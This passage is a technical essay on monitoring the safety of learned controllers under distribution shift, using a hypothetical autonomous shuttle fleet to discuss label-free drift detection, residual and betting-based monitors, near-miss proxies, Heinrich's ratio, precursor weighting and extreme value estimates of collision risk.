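$$P_A(\varphi = 1) = \int P\big(\varphi(x_1,\dots,x_n,U)=1\big)\,dP(x_1,\dots,x_n) = P_B(\varphi = 1).$$

The two are equal because P(Y|X) does not appear in the integral. A monitor that has a 5% chance of raising an alarm in world A has the same chance in world B, however sophisticated $\varphi$ is and however many hours it covers.

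The same argument applies to a monitor that estimates the risk. Its estimate has the same distribution in both worlds, but the true rates differ by 0.725, so the estimate must be wrong by an average of 0.36 or more in at least one world.

Labelled data from before the change don't help, because they are also the same in both worlds. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) assume an observer who knows the full distribution of inputs and labels before the change and the full distribution of inputs after it. Their Proposition 1 states that, without further assumptions, this observer can identify a classifier's new accuracy if and only if those two distributions determine a single new P(Y|X).

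The "if" half holds because P(X) and P(Y|X) together determine a classifier's accuracy. For the "only if" half, suppose that two versions of P(Y|X) both fit what the observer knows. Garg and colleagues construct a classifier that answers 0 wherever the first version makes the label 1 more likely than the second does, and 1 wherever it makes that label less likely. This classifier has a higher error under the first version, so the observer can't tell which of the two error rates is the true one. Another classifier might happen to have the same error under both versions, so the result rules out only a method that works for every classifier. Corollary 1 states that, without assumptions about the classifier, no method of estimating accuracy works under every kind of shift.

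A hypothetical example shows how badly a method can go wrong under the wrong assumption. A shuttle's pedestrian sensor gives a high or low reading at each crossing, and the shuttle brakes only if the reading is high. In 1,000 reference crossings, a person stepped out at 100, and the sensor missed 20 of them. High readings then rise from 170 to 310 per 1,000 crossings. More people may be stepping out, with the sensor detecting the same share of them as before. Or the shuttles may be visiting more places that produce high readings, with a person as likely to step out after a given reading as before.

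| Per 1,000 crossings | Person, high reading | Person, low reading (missed) | Nobody, high reading | Nobody, low reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference period | 80 | 20 | 90 | 810 |
| More people step out | 240 | 60 | 70 | 630 |
| Readings mean the same as before | 146 | 17 | 164 | 673 |

Both explanations fit the new readings exactly. Under one of them the number of missed pedestrians triples, and under the other it falls.

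Garg and colleagues make the same comparison with two bell curves and state that the two error estimates differ for every classifier. This is too strong, because the estimates are equal when the reference classes are equally common and the classifier splits the curves at their midpoint. The mistake comes from a term with the wrong sign in the last line of their derivation. Their corollary still holds, since it needs only one classifier for which the estimates differ.

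Collecting more inputs does not help either. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that return a set of plausible labels instead of one. The set should contain the true label at a stated rate, such as 90%, for each class separately, so that good results on common classes cannot hide failures on rare ones. The paper constructs two situations with the same reference data and the same new inputs. In one, a certain class occurs only in region B of the input space. In the other, it also occurs in region A, where the classifier considers it implausible.

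A method without new labels behaves identically in both situations. To meet the 90% target in both, it has to include the implausible class in region A even when the class never occurs there, which makes its sets larger than necessary. Unlimited unlabelled data would reveal the input distribution perfectly but would not allow smaller sets. A modest number of labels helps. With ten classes, a 90% target and 95% confidence, the audit that Han and colleagues propose needs 57 labelled examples per class to set any finite cut-off, and more to set an accurate one.

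### Assumptions that restore an answer, and why they are hard to check

These results apply when the shift can be of any kind. An operator who can rule out some kinds of shift may be able to calculate the new risk from unlabelled inputs. Three assumptions that do this are common.

*Covariate shift* means that only P(X) changes, as in virtual drift, and that every new situation also occurred in the reference data. The new risk can then be calculated from the reference data by weighting each situation by its new frequency divided by its old one. If the share of wet hours rises from 5% to 20%, each wet hour in the reference data counts four times and each dry hour 0.84 times, which gives the 1.4 collisions per million hours calculated earlier.

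The shuttle operator can check without labels whether the reference data include all the new situations, some of which, such as the first snow, may be missing. Checking that P(Y|X) has stayed the same requires labels from the new period. The weekly controller updates also break this assumption, since a new policy changes P(Y|X). Even if P(Y|X) stayed the same, the operator would have very few events to reweight when estimating wet-road risk, because at the reference rates the fleet has about one injury collision a year on wet roads.

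In Cao's data, the assumption would have given a falsely reassuring answer for South Dakota. Cao fitted a simple model on Californian data to predict when the income model would be wrong. Its average prediction was almost exactly right in California but 9.2 percentage points too low in South Dakota. That implies a predicted error of about 18.6%, which is within the limit, when the true error was 27.8%. The error model may have fitted poorly in places, but inputs alone would not have revealed that either.

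*Label shift* is the reverse assumption, that the classes become more or less common but the distribution of inputs within each class, P(X|Y), does not change. In the pedestrian example, the operator can then estimate how often a person steps out from the share of high readings. If that happens at a share p of crossings, then 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.31, so p is 30%. This works only if the classes produce different distributions of inputs. The assumption is natural when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. For a controller whose label is a collision, the situation comes before the outcome, so there is little reason to expect P(X|Y) to stay fixed.

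Even if label shift holds, it is nearly useless for monitoring rare outcomes. If collisions go from one to two per million hours while P(X|Y) stays the same, the distribution of an hour's inputs changes by at most one part in a million. If hours are independent, a monitor using a week's 77,000 hours of inputs is therefore at most 7.7 percentage points more likely to raise an alarm than if the collision rate had not changed. The operator would do about as well by waiting for collisions.

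In a *bounded change*, no combination of input and outcome becomes more than $M$ times as common as it was, so the risk can be at most $M$ times the old risk. The shuttles start from a risk of 0.725, so they are certain to stay under the limit of 1 if $M$ is no more than 1.38. Inputs can show that a proposed bound is too small, but never that it is large enough. For example, if wet hours become four times as common, $M$ must be at least 4, and an $M$ of 4 guarantees only that the risk is at most 2.9.

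An engineer may still have good reason to make one of these assumptions. A shuttle company that has moved unchanged vehicles from one dry district to another has better grounds for assuming covariate shift than one that has just installed new software. Those grounds come from knowing what changed, which the company could not learn from the inputs alone.

### Benchmarks of detectors that use no labels

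It is hard to tell which detector is best, even when the only aim is to detect a change in the inputs. Lukats and colleagues found 61 publications on detection without labels, but only ten described a detector that met their criteria. They excluded 21 because the method needed labels at some point, and 12 because the algorithm was not described precisely enough to reproduce. Three of the ten detectors were too slow or depended on chance, so the researchers ran the other seven on eleven streams of real data.

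They recommend three detectors, depending on what the user wants to optimise. The Discriminative Drift Detector trains a classifier to separate the two windows. The Image-Based Drift Detector uses the mean squared difference between them. Semi-Parametric Log-Likelihood fits a mixture of bell curves to one window and measures how well that mixture fits the other.

The recommendation comes with a large caveat, because only one of the eleven streams had known drift times. On the others, Lukats and colleagues had to judge a detector by how much a classifier improved when the detector's alarms triggered retraining. Frequent retraining often improves a classifier whether or not anything has drifted, so a detector that alarms too often can score well. They also found problems with two other measures, one of which was meant to correct for this bias.

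Cerqueira and colleagues shuffled seven real data sets, whose drift times were unknown, and inserted changes at known points. They tested 14 detectors, and SEED, STEPD and ABCD performed best overall. Tuning a detector's settings on other data sets gave significantly better results than the defaults. The shuffling deliberately removes seasonal and other patterns over time. For the shuttles, these patterns would be a main source of unwanted alarms, so the benchmark's false-alarm rates may be lower than they would be in a fleet. One of the inserted changes swaps class labels but leaves the inputs unchanged, so by the two-world argument, a detector that uses only inputs cannot find it.

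*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) found that published rankings of detectors can change substantially under a stricter evaluation, and that no detector was best on all three of speed, precision and stability of alarms. It ran every detector with its standard settings, so some results might change with the tuning that Cerqueira and colleagues recommend.

All of these rankings depend on how alarms are scored. Cerqueira and colleagues count an alarm as correct if the data changed shortly before it, so an alarm in DC, where the model improved, would count as a success. A shuttle operator learns more by replaying its own history, including at least one full winter, and counting the alarms each detector would have raised in periods that turned out to be safe.

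### Changes that move inputs and risk together

The two-world argument proves that some harmful changes leave no trace in the inputs, but many others do leave one, so input tests still have some value for safety. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* points out that a test without labels can detect mixture drift, in which P(X) and P(Y|X) change together. Cerqueira and colleagues note that a change in what each class looks like often shows up in the inputs as well. In all four states where Cao's income model exceeded its limit, the input distribution had clearly shifted.

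Input tests are also fast. If the share of wet hours rises from 5% to 20%, the shuttles' risk almost doubles. The operator can see the wetter roads within weeks, but would need more than a year of collision records to see the effect.

How much an alarm should worry the operator depends on how often input changes have been harmful in the same application. In Cao's screening, this differed greatly between two models. The commuting model's error was more than two percentage points over the limit in 42 of 50 places outside California. The error of a model of public health insurance coverage exceeded the limit by that much in none of the 50, and was at most about 1.5 points over. The commuting model may have been unusually fragile, because its error was also 7.8 points higher on new Californian records than on its training data.

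An input alarm is therefore a reason to investigate. The operator can find out which inputs changed and whether the weather, a sensor or a software update explains it, and can direct scarce labels to the affected period. If a condition known to be dangerous, such as wet roads, has become more common, the operator can slow the shuttles before anyone has confirmed that the risk is higher.

What an input test can detect also depends on what the controller measures. When the distance sensor reads 10% too long, the controller still keeps the displayed gap at its target of 22 metres, so the distribution of displayed gaps hardly changes while the true gap shrinks to 20 metres. If the shuttle also has a camera, the vehicle ahead looks larger than before at the same displayed gap, and a test on both inputs together can detect the mismatch. With the distance sensor alone, the operator would have almost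 no evidence of the error until the shuttles had to brake.

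## Choosing signals that a control loop gives at once

The distance sensor's 10% overestimate is easier to detect when the operator looks at its readings in order. When a shuttle approaches a parked car at 10 m/s, it covers 10 metres in a second, but the measured gap shrinks by 11 metres. An input test that compares two windows of gaps ignores the order of the readings, so it misses this mismatch.

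A controller's sensors record the next state within seconds of each action, whereas a program that sorts photographs or loan applications has to wait for someone to supply the correct answer. Each step of the control loop yields a state $x_k$, an action $u_k$ and a result $x_{k+1}$, so the operator gets prompt labels for the relation $P(x_{k+1} \mid x_k, u_k)$ even though accident labels arrive late. A real drift in the tyres, the brakes or the behaviour of other drivers changes this relation, so the operator can test for it directly. This test cannot detect the faulty seat belts, because they do not change how the vehicle moves.

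### Prediction residuals

A *prediction residual* is the difference between the state a model forecasts and the state the sensors measure. Suppose a shuttle is stopping on a wet road and its controller commands a deceleration of $a = 5$ m/s². The forecast stopping distance from speed $v$ is $v^2/2a$, or 10 metres from 10 m/s. Actual distances vary with the road surface and the number of passengers, say with a standard deviation of 10% of the forecast. With worn tyres the shuttle decelerates at only about 4.5 m/s² in the wet, so it needs about 10% more distance on average.

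The monitor divides each residual by its standard deviation to get a normalised error $z$, which makes stops from different speeds comparable. It then accumulates the evidence with a CUSUM chart. For normally distributed errors, the log-ratio between "one standard deviation too long" and "as forecast" is $z - \tfrac12$, so each stop adds that amount and the chart resets to zero whenever the sum turns negative. These are four stops by a shuttle with worn tyres:

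| Speed | Forecast | Measured | $z$ | Added | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10.0 m | 11.2 m | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 8 m/s | 6.4 m | 6.2 m | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 12 m/s | 14.4 m | 17.0 m | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 10 m/s | 10.0 m | 11.3 m | 1.3 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

On worn tyres the sum gains half a point per stop on average. If a shuttle makes one firm stop an hour and 5% of its hours are wet, it makes 200 firm stops in the wet each year, and the fleet makes 200,000. Allowing one false alarm in ten years across all 1,000 charts gives a threshold of ln 2,000,000, or 14.5. A shuttle with worn tyres reaches that after about 29 stops, which takes seven or eight weeks. A shuttle running exactly at the safe limit would have an injury collision about once in 250 years.

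A fleet-wide chart would reveal a bad batch of tyres on every shuttle much sooner, because it would collect 29 wet stops within minutes of the rain starting. But those stops share one storm and one kind of road surface, so they provide less evidence than 29 independent stops would.

Gentle stops and most stops on dry roads leave the tyres with grip to spare, so the measured stopping distance matches the forecast however worn the tyres are. Wear that builds up over a dry summer therefore doesn't show in the measurements until autumn. The operator can get evidence of it earlier by having each shuttle brake firmly on a wetted strip at the depot.

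The forecasting model also has to stay fixed. If the operator retrains it every week along with the controller, it learns the longer stopping distances and the residuals shrink back to zero, even though the shuttle still needs the extra metre to stop.

The forecast takes the controller's action as an input, so a new policy does not make it less accurate. Weekly updates therefore do not cause false alarms, but the operator also cannot detect a bad update from the residuals. If an update makes a controller halve its following distance, the physics does not change, and the forecasts stay accurate even if a collision follows.

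### Is the world still one the controller was designed for?

Engineers usually prove a controller safe for a probabilistic model of the vehicle and its surroundings, so the proof is only as reliable as the model. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the model during operation. At each step, the model forecasts a probability for every possible next state, and a monitor scores the forecast against the state that occurs, for instance with the Brier score, the squared error between the forecast probabilities and the outcome. The monitor reports an interval for the average score that is valid at all times simultaneously with a stated probability. A weighted version can count some transitions more heavily, such as an exit from a group of states that the model treats as safe and inescapable. Because the average covers the whole history, it responds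 to a recent change as slowly as the running risk does.

A single model learned from limited data is almost certainly a little wrong, and a monitor with enough data will eventually reject it over differences that do not matter. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests a *robust model*, which gives a set of plausible probabilities for the next state in each situation. If the safety proof covers every member of the set, it still holds when the system drifts within the set, so the monitor needs to raise an alarm only when the system drifts outside it.

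Their monitor works like a gambler betting against the model. It starts with a wealth of 1. Before each step it sets a payoff for every possible next state, and the payoff for the state that occurs multiplies its wealth. Each bet must be fair, meaning that its average payoff is at most 1 under every probability in the set. While the model holds, fair bets cannot make wealth grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A monitor that raises an alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, no matter how long it runs.

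Kurečka and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that moves left or right along a line of cells. The design set allows an intended move to succeed with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85. In reality, a wind blows to the right, so moves right succeed 95% of the time and moves left 55%. For a move right, a bet that pays 1.1 on success and 0.4 on failure is fair, because its average payoff inside the set is at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. In the wind, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by 0.95 ln 1.1 + 0.05 ln 0.4, or about 0.045 per step. If the agent always moves right, the wealth reaches 20 after about 67 steps. A bet that pays 1/0.85 on success and nothing on failure is also fair, but it loses everything at the first failure.

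Suppose the shuttles' design set allows 10% to 20% of firm wet stops to overrun the forecast by more than a tenth. About 16% do on good tyres, and half do on worn ones. A bet that multiplies its wealth by 2.5 after an overrun and by 0.625 otherwise is fair at a 20% overrun rate. On worn tyres, its wealth reaches the alarm threshold of 20 after about 13 stops. With 1,000 shuttles, a 5% chance of a false alarm on each could produce 50 false alarms. Dividing the 5% by 1,000 raises the threshold to 20,000 and the wait on worn tyres to about 44 stops.

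The same bet loses money while the tyres are good, and after 100 good stops the wealth is so small that it would take about 125 further stops on worn tyres to trigger an alarm. Kurečka and colleagues' construction can fall back on a neutral bet that leaves the wealth unchanged whatever happens. An operator can also restart the wealth at 1 at fixed intervals, but each restart brings a new 5% chance of a false alarm.

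How quickly such a monitor detects a mismatch depends on the information it uses to bet. In one version of the windy line, where the agent chose "left" 90% of the time, an ideal monitor given the actual wind needed about 130 steps. A monitor that learned each transition separately needed about 2,100 because it had to estimate the same wind again in every cell. One that used only forecast scores, as Henzinger and colleagues do, needed about 1,200, and one that also used the cell's position needed about 350.

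Scores alone can fail to show the wind at all. If the agent moves left and right equally often, the average Brier score is 0.175 for right moves and 0.575 for left moves. Their mean is 0.375, exactly the score expected in still air from a model with a success rate of 0.75. Averaging could hide drift in the same way if shuttles' stops became longer on wet roads and shorter on newly laid asphalt, which is a reason to keep separate charts for separate conditions.

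Kurečka and colleagues checked for false alarms in 90 identity cases, where the model matched the simulated environment exactly, and in 58 model-aligned cases, where the two differed but the set still contained the true environment. They ran 300 traces of up to 10,000 steps per case at the 5% level, and in every case fewer than 5% of the traces led to a false alarm. If the true rate had been 5%, about half of the cases would have reached or exceeded it, so the monitors were more cautious than their guarantee requires.

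An ideal monitor that knew the true dynamics raised an alarm in 210,221 traces, pooled across environments. The new monitor missed 5.0% of these, the score-based monitor 15.8%, and the transition-by-transition monitor 21.5%. On the grid worlds, adding the agent's position to the monitor's inputs nearly doubled the number of traces in which the new monitor detected the mismatch. A shuttle operator would do well to give the monitor data on road wetness and tyre age. All 23 environments were simulated and had a finite set of states, so a real vehicle's continuous speeds and gaps would first have to be grouped into bins.

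*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) uses similar bets to test the safety proof, called a certificate, rather than the model. The certificate typically gives each state a score that does not rise on average and is high in unsafe states, so the system is unlikely to reach them. Testing the certificate is closer to what a safety monitor needs, because stops that became shorter than forecast would contradict the model but need not break the certificate.

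### Other prompt signals and their blind spots

Four other families of signal are available without waiting for accidents. The rates below are those of the invented shuttle fleet.

| Signal | What it measures | Usual rate | A drift it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residuals and model tests | whether the vehicle and its surroundings respond as forecast | every step, but only one informative stop in 20 hours for tyre wear | an update that makes the controller follow too closely |
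| Danger-threshold crossings | how often a gap, speed or deceleration passes a stated danger level | 1 severe near miss per 1,000 hours | a shuttle that overlooks pedestrians and so never brakes for them |
| Activations of a backup or safety filter | how often another system has to replace the learned controller's action | 1 per 1,000 hours for the emergency brake | a brake that still activates but stops the shuttle less reliably |
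| Operator overrides | how often a person judges that the controller is going wrong | 4 per 1,000 hours, depending on how closely people watch | hazards that the supervisor notices too late |
| Disagreement with a frozen controller | how far the learned policy has moved | every decision | worn tyres, which leave both controllers' choices the same |

Threshold crossings are far more common than crashes, but the ratio depends on the type of road. Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, compared hard braking recorded through Google's Android Auto with police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Across road types, they found 0.002 to 0.03 hard-braking events per mile, against roughly 2 to 8 crashes per million miles. There were about 300 hard-braking events per crash on Virginia's highways with ordinary junctions and about 4,300 on California's arterial roads.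 If a fleet moved from one kind of road to the other, its hard-braking count could jump without the fleet becoming any more dangerous. Whether crossings predict accidents is a separate question, and answering it requires data on both.

Hard-braking counts can also fall as a vehicle becomes less safe, because avoiding a crash sometimes requires hard braking. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' 2026 rules, *Order to Adopt*, require test operators to report braking that exceeds 5 m/s² for at least half a second and cuts speed by at least 3 m/s. A vehicle whose worn tyres limit it to 4.5 m/s² in the wet will rarely record such an event, so the count falls as the tyres wear. The rule also applies only on roads with a posted limit of 35 miles per hour or more, so it would exclude a shuttle that runs only on slower streets.

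A backup system detects only the dangers it can sense. If the emergency brake uses the same distance sensor as the learned controller, and the sensor overestimates distance by 10%, the error affects both systems and the brake activates later than it should.

To measure disagreement, the operator runs an old version of the controller alongside the current one and records how far their chosen actions differ on the same input. Comparing the controller only with a recent version can miss slow drift. Suppose every weekly update shortens the following distance by 1%. A comparison with the previous week's version never shows more than a 1% change, but after a year, a comparison with the originally approved version shows that the distance has shrunk from 22 metres to 13.

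An improvement produces as much disagreement between controllers as a fault does, so disagreement does not show which controller is right. For forecasts, the next state can show which was more accurate. Henzinger and colleagues score a new forecasting model and a trusted one on the same observations, and their monitor could often identify the better model after a few hundred. Actions cannot be compared this way, because the old controller's choice was never carried out. Disagreement between models can also be used to estimate error rates on unlabelled inputs, but this requires further assumptions.

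### When the count changes but the danger does not

Every signal that counts events depends on how an event is defined, so changing the definition changes the count. Suppose the shuttles' emergency brake activates when a collision is less than 1.5 seconds away, and 300 approaches cross that threshold in four weeks. Engineers then lower the threshold to 1.2 seconds because passengers complained about unnecessary stops. At the same time, the learned controller gets worse. In the next four weeks, 450 approaches come within 1.5 seconds, but only 225 of them come within 1.2 seconds and activate the brake. Logged activations fall by 25%, although the number of dangerous approaches has risen by 50%.

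The operator can avoid this by logging the time to collision itself and counting the approaches that reach 1.5 seconds in every period. This works because approaches reach 1.5 seconds before the retuned brake acts. If the engineers had instead raised the trigger from 1.2 seconds to 1.5, the brake would cut off approaches that might have reached 1.2, and only a simulation could estimate how many would have.

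What supervisors treat as a reason to override can change without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose five situations per 1,000 hours warrant stepping in and supervisors do so in 80% of them, giving four overrides. A year later there are ten such situations, but the supervisors have grown used to the shuttles and step in only 30% of the time, giving three. A manager who reads the falling count as progress might then assign fewer supervisors, which would lower it further. One way to separate the two effects is to show the supervisors the same recorded scenes every month and ask when they would have stepped in, since a drop in interventions on identical scenes reflects a change in the supervisors.

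For example, California required companies testing self-driving cars in the state to file yearly disengagement reports on how often their cars left autonomous mode. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* limited these reports to deactivations after a detected failure of the technology, or when safe operation required the driver to take over immediately. Each company had to decide which takeovers safety had required, so two companies with identical cars and equally careful drivers could report very different numbers.

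California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* later described the rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. The text of the rule is narrower, so someone comparing two companies' reports cannot be sure which reading either company followed. The DMV dropped the reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announced the replacement rules in April 2026. They cover system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking. A test driver's takeover now counts only if it responds to a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably. A company that used to report 100 takeovers a year, 30 of them in response to such malfunctions, would now report 30 even if its cars had not changed. The takeover rule applies only to testing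 with a driver on board, so a company's series of takeovers ends when it removes its drivers and files reports of stranded vehicles instead.

The new count is narrower and comes monthly instead of yearly, which should make it more useful for monitoring. But someone still has to judge whether a driver took over because of a malfunction or out of caution.

### Criteria for choosing a signal

*Causal position before the accident.* A signal should come early in the chain of events that leads to harm. Li and colleagues cite earlier research on near-crashes, which requires that the substitute event have a similar cause to the crash and that the two be strongly correlated in frequency. The operator can check the first condition in advance by tracing how a particular fault would lead to a collision and seeing whether the signal would change along the way. The time to collision before anyone brakes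 passes this test for worn tyres, poor detection and short following distances, provided that a sensor other than the controller's own measures it. Hard braking fails the test when the fault is poor detection.

The signal has to occur often enough for the monitor to detect a change in time to act on it. To detect a doubling in the signal's rate within the week between updates, with one false alarm in ten years, the shuttle fleet needs a signal that normally occurs at least about once per 4,000 hours. Severe near misses easily meet this threshold, which applies to changes that affect the whole fleet. Detecting a fault in one shuttle requires a signal that shuttle produces often, because it drives only 77 hours a week.

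A signal should not depend on the learned controller's own sensors or model, because the same fault could then corrupt both the signal and the controller. The shuttle operator could measure speed from the wheels and check it against satellite positioning, and should keep the forecasting model out of the weekly retraining. A signal is also less independent if the controller is trained to improve it. If the operator penalises hard braking during training, the controller will learn to brake less hard, and the hard-braking count will fall whether or not the streets are safer.

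The rule for what counts as an event may change, so a count is safer to rely on if the operator stores the underlying measurement and can recount old periods under the new rule. This is possible for braking distance and time to collision, but not for a supervisor's decision to step in. When a rule has to change, the operator should count under both versions for a while to measure how much the change shifts the count.

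No family of signals does well on all four criteria, but residuals and disagreement with the approved controller complement each other. Disagreement covers the controller's choice of action, and residuals cover much of what that action leads to. The shuttle operator could monitor both continuously, add the fixed count of approaches within 1.5 seconds, and treat overrides as a reason to review individual cases.

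## Testing whether a proxy tracks the accident rate

A near-miss count is a useful safety signal only if it rises when accidents become more likely. Whether it does depends on the second factor in this product:

$$\text{accident rate} = \text{near-miss rate} \times \text{accident-to-near-miss ratio}.$$

The near-miss count doesn't measure the ratio of injury collisions to near misses. At their limit, the shuttles have 4,000 severe near misses and four injury collisions a year, or one collision per 1,000 near misses. If the ratio rises to one in 500 while near misses stay at 4,000, collisions double to eight a year and the near-miss chart stays flat. The operator can then detect the doubling only from the collision record, which takes 14 months with a tuned threshold, or 11 years by the first-order formula.

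For the product to equal the accident rate, every accident must also cross the near-miss threshold first. A shuttle that never detects a pedestrian may record nothing unusual before the impact. Near-miss counts omit such accidents, which add a separate term to the accident rate.

### Two ways for the ratio to double

Suppose that 3,600 of the shuttles' near misses involve a vehicle ahead and 400 involve a pedestrian. About 1 in 1,800 near misses with a vehicle leads to an injury, compared with 1 in 200 with a pedestrian. The overall ratio of injuries to near misses can then double because a larger share of near misses involve pedestrians, or because every near miss becomes more dangerous, for instance when worn emergency brakes fail twice as often.

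| | Vehicle ahead | Pedestrian | All near misses | Expected injury collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3,600 | 400 | 4,000 | 4 |
| New routes with more pedestrians | 2,700 | 1,300 | 4,000 | 8 |
| Worn emergency brakes | 3,600 | 400 | 4,000 | 8 |

Separate counts quickly show the change of routes, because pedestrian near misses rise from about 8 a week to 25, but the counts give no information about the brakes.

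Checking the ratio of accidents to proxy events directly requires accidents, which are too scarce to rely on and are the reason for using a proxy. If a fleet has 4,000 near misses in each of two years, with four collisions in the first year and eight in the second, the observed number of collisions per near miss doubles. Even if the underlying ratio had stayed the same, so that each of the twelve collisions was equally likely to fall in either year, there would be a 19% chance of eight or more falling in the second.

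Outcomes more serious than a near miss but less serious than an injury, such as scraped bumpers, can be used to test part of the link between the two. If the fleet has two of these minor contacts a week, the operator could detect a doubling of contacts per near miss in about two months. The operator would still have to assume that the number of injuries per contact had not changed.

### The dispute over Heinrich's ratio

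Safety managers have long treated the ratio of minor incidents to serious accidents as roughly constant. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), H. W. Heinrich estimated that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. In 1969 Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million reports from 297 companies and arrived at 600 incidents without injury or damage for each serious injury. Road-safety researchers use a similar "safety pyramid". *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) reproduces one whose categories include fatal, injury and damage-only crashes.

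Many companies concluded that cutting minor incidents would reduce serious ones in proportion. Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, argued that this does not follow, because serious injuries often have different causes from minor ones. He also reported that Heinrich's original records were no longer available, so nobody can check the figures. The best-known case supporting his argument is the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people. An independent panel under James Baker found that BP had taken falling rates of personal injury as a sign that its refineries were under control, but injuries such as slips and falls have little to do with whether a tower overfills with flammable liquid.

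Heinrich's defenders can still make a weaker claim, that near misses and accidents of the same type share causes. Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf tested this on British railways in 2004 and found qualified support for it. The weaker claim does not imply that every type has the same ratio of near misses to accidents. If the shuttle operator halves the near misses with vehicles ahead and the ratio within each type stays the same, total near misses fall by 45%, from 4,000 to 2,200, but expected collisions fall by only 25%, from four to three.

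Ratios can also differ greatly between types of road, as the hard-braking data from Li and colleagues showed. Cavadas, Azevedo and colleagues (2018), in *Road safety of passing maneuvers*, note that it is hard to ensure the ratio stays stable, and that it gives little information about how accidents physically happen.

### Weighting events instead of counting them

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has dealt with this problem since 1979. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme reviews incidents at nuclear plants and estimates how close each one came to damaging the reactor core. Analysts set the equipment that failed in the incident to "failed" in a risk model of the plant, then calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. This is called the *conditional core damage probability*. If equipment was out of order but nothing else happened, they calculate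 how much this raised the probability of core damage during that time.

The NRC generally counts an incident as a precursor if it raised the estimated probability of core damage by at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if the increase was at least one in a thousand. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, down to the thin inner lining. Nobody was hurt and the lining held. The NRC estimated that the cavity raised the probability of core damage by about 6 in 1,000, so it counted as much as 6,000 incidents at the one-in-a-million threshold.

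For the shuttles, the same method gives each near miss with a vehicle ahead a weight of 1/1,800 and each one with a pedestrian a weight of 1/200. When the routes change, the yearly total of the weights rises from 4 to 8, while the yearly number of near misses stays at 4,000.

The method also covers dangerous conditions in which no near miss occurs. Suppose a shuttle drives for 50 hours without incident while its emergency brake is disconnected, and dangerous situations arise once per thousand hours on average. The chance of meeting one during the drive was about 5%, and without the brake it would probably have ended in a collision, so the drive has a weight of about 0.05. If a working brake fails once in 1,000 activations, an ordinary activation has a weight of 0.001, so the drive counts as much as about 50 activations.

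The weights come from a model, and the total is accurate only if they are. If the brakes wear and nobody adjusts the weights, the total stays at 4. But the operator can measure some of the probabilities without waiting for accidents. By the rule of three, 3,000 test stops without a failure show with 95% confidence that the brake fails no more than once in 1,000 stops. For a fleet of 1,000 shuttles, that is three stops each at the depot. These tests have to resemble real emergencies, and they don't cover any path to an accident that the model omits.

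### Estimating the chance of contact from how close near misses came

*Extreme value theory*, the statistics of rare extremes, provides a way to estimate the ratio from the near misses. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of floods larger than any on record. Traffic researchers use it to extrapolate from near misses to collisions.

The operator first chooses a measure of severity that has a known value at contact. *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (Abdel-Aty, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the most common one, *time to collision*, which is the time until two vehicles would meet if both kept their current speed and heading. A shuttle 15 metres behind a car and closing at 10 m/s has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. For each encounter, the operator records the smallest value and reverses its sign, so that larger numbers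 are more dangerous and contact is at zero.

The operator then keeps only the encounters beyond a threshold, here those closer than 1.5 seconds, and discards the rest. For a wide class of distributions, the part beyond a high enough threshold has approximately the same form, the *generalised Pareto distribution*. The probability that an encounter goes more than $y$ seconds past the threshold is

$$P(\text{excess} > y) = \left(1 + \xi\,\frac{y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

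The *scale* $\sigma$ sets how far past the threshold encounters typically go, and the *shape* $\xi$ sets how quickly encounters become rarer at the extreme. If the shape is negative, no encounter can go further than $\sigma/|\xi|$ past the threshold. Software finds the values of $\sigma$ and $\xi$ that best fit the retained encounters.

The last step is to extrapolate to contact, which lies 1.5 seconds past the threshold. With a shape of −0.2 and a scale of 0.35, the formula gives

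$$\left(1 - 0.2 \times \frac{1.5}{0.35}\right)^{5} = \left(\frac{1}{7}\right)^{5} \approx 0.00006,$$

so about 6 encounters in 100,000 reach contact. No accident went into the calculation.

Suppose the controller becomes slightly more aggressive and the scale rises by 10%, to 0.385. This table shows the effect on 1,000 encounters closer than 1.5 seconds, which is roughly a year's worth if the operator counts only vehicles turning across a shuttle's path.

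| | Scale 0.35 | Scale 0.385 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer than 1.5 s | 1,000 | 1,000 | none |
| Closer than 1.0 s | 186 | 222 | +20% |
| Closer than 0.5 s | 14 | 26 | +77% |
| Contact | 0.06 | 0.52 | about 9 times as many |

The number of near misses stays the same, but contacts rise from one in 17 years to one in two years. The average closest approach falls only from 1.21 to 1.18 seconds. If the baseline is well measured, about 470 encounters give an 80% chance of detecting that fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The operator would collect that many encounters in less than six months and learn of the change before the first additional contact was likely, which is the main reason to record how severe each near miss was.

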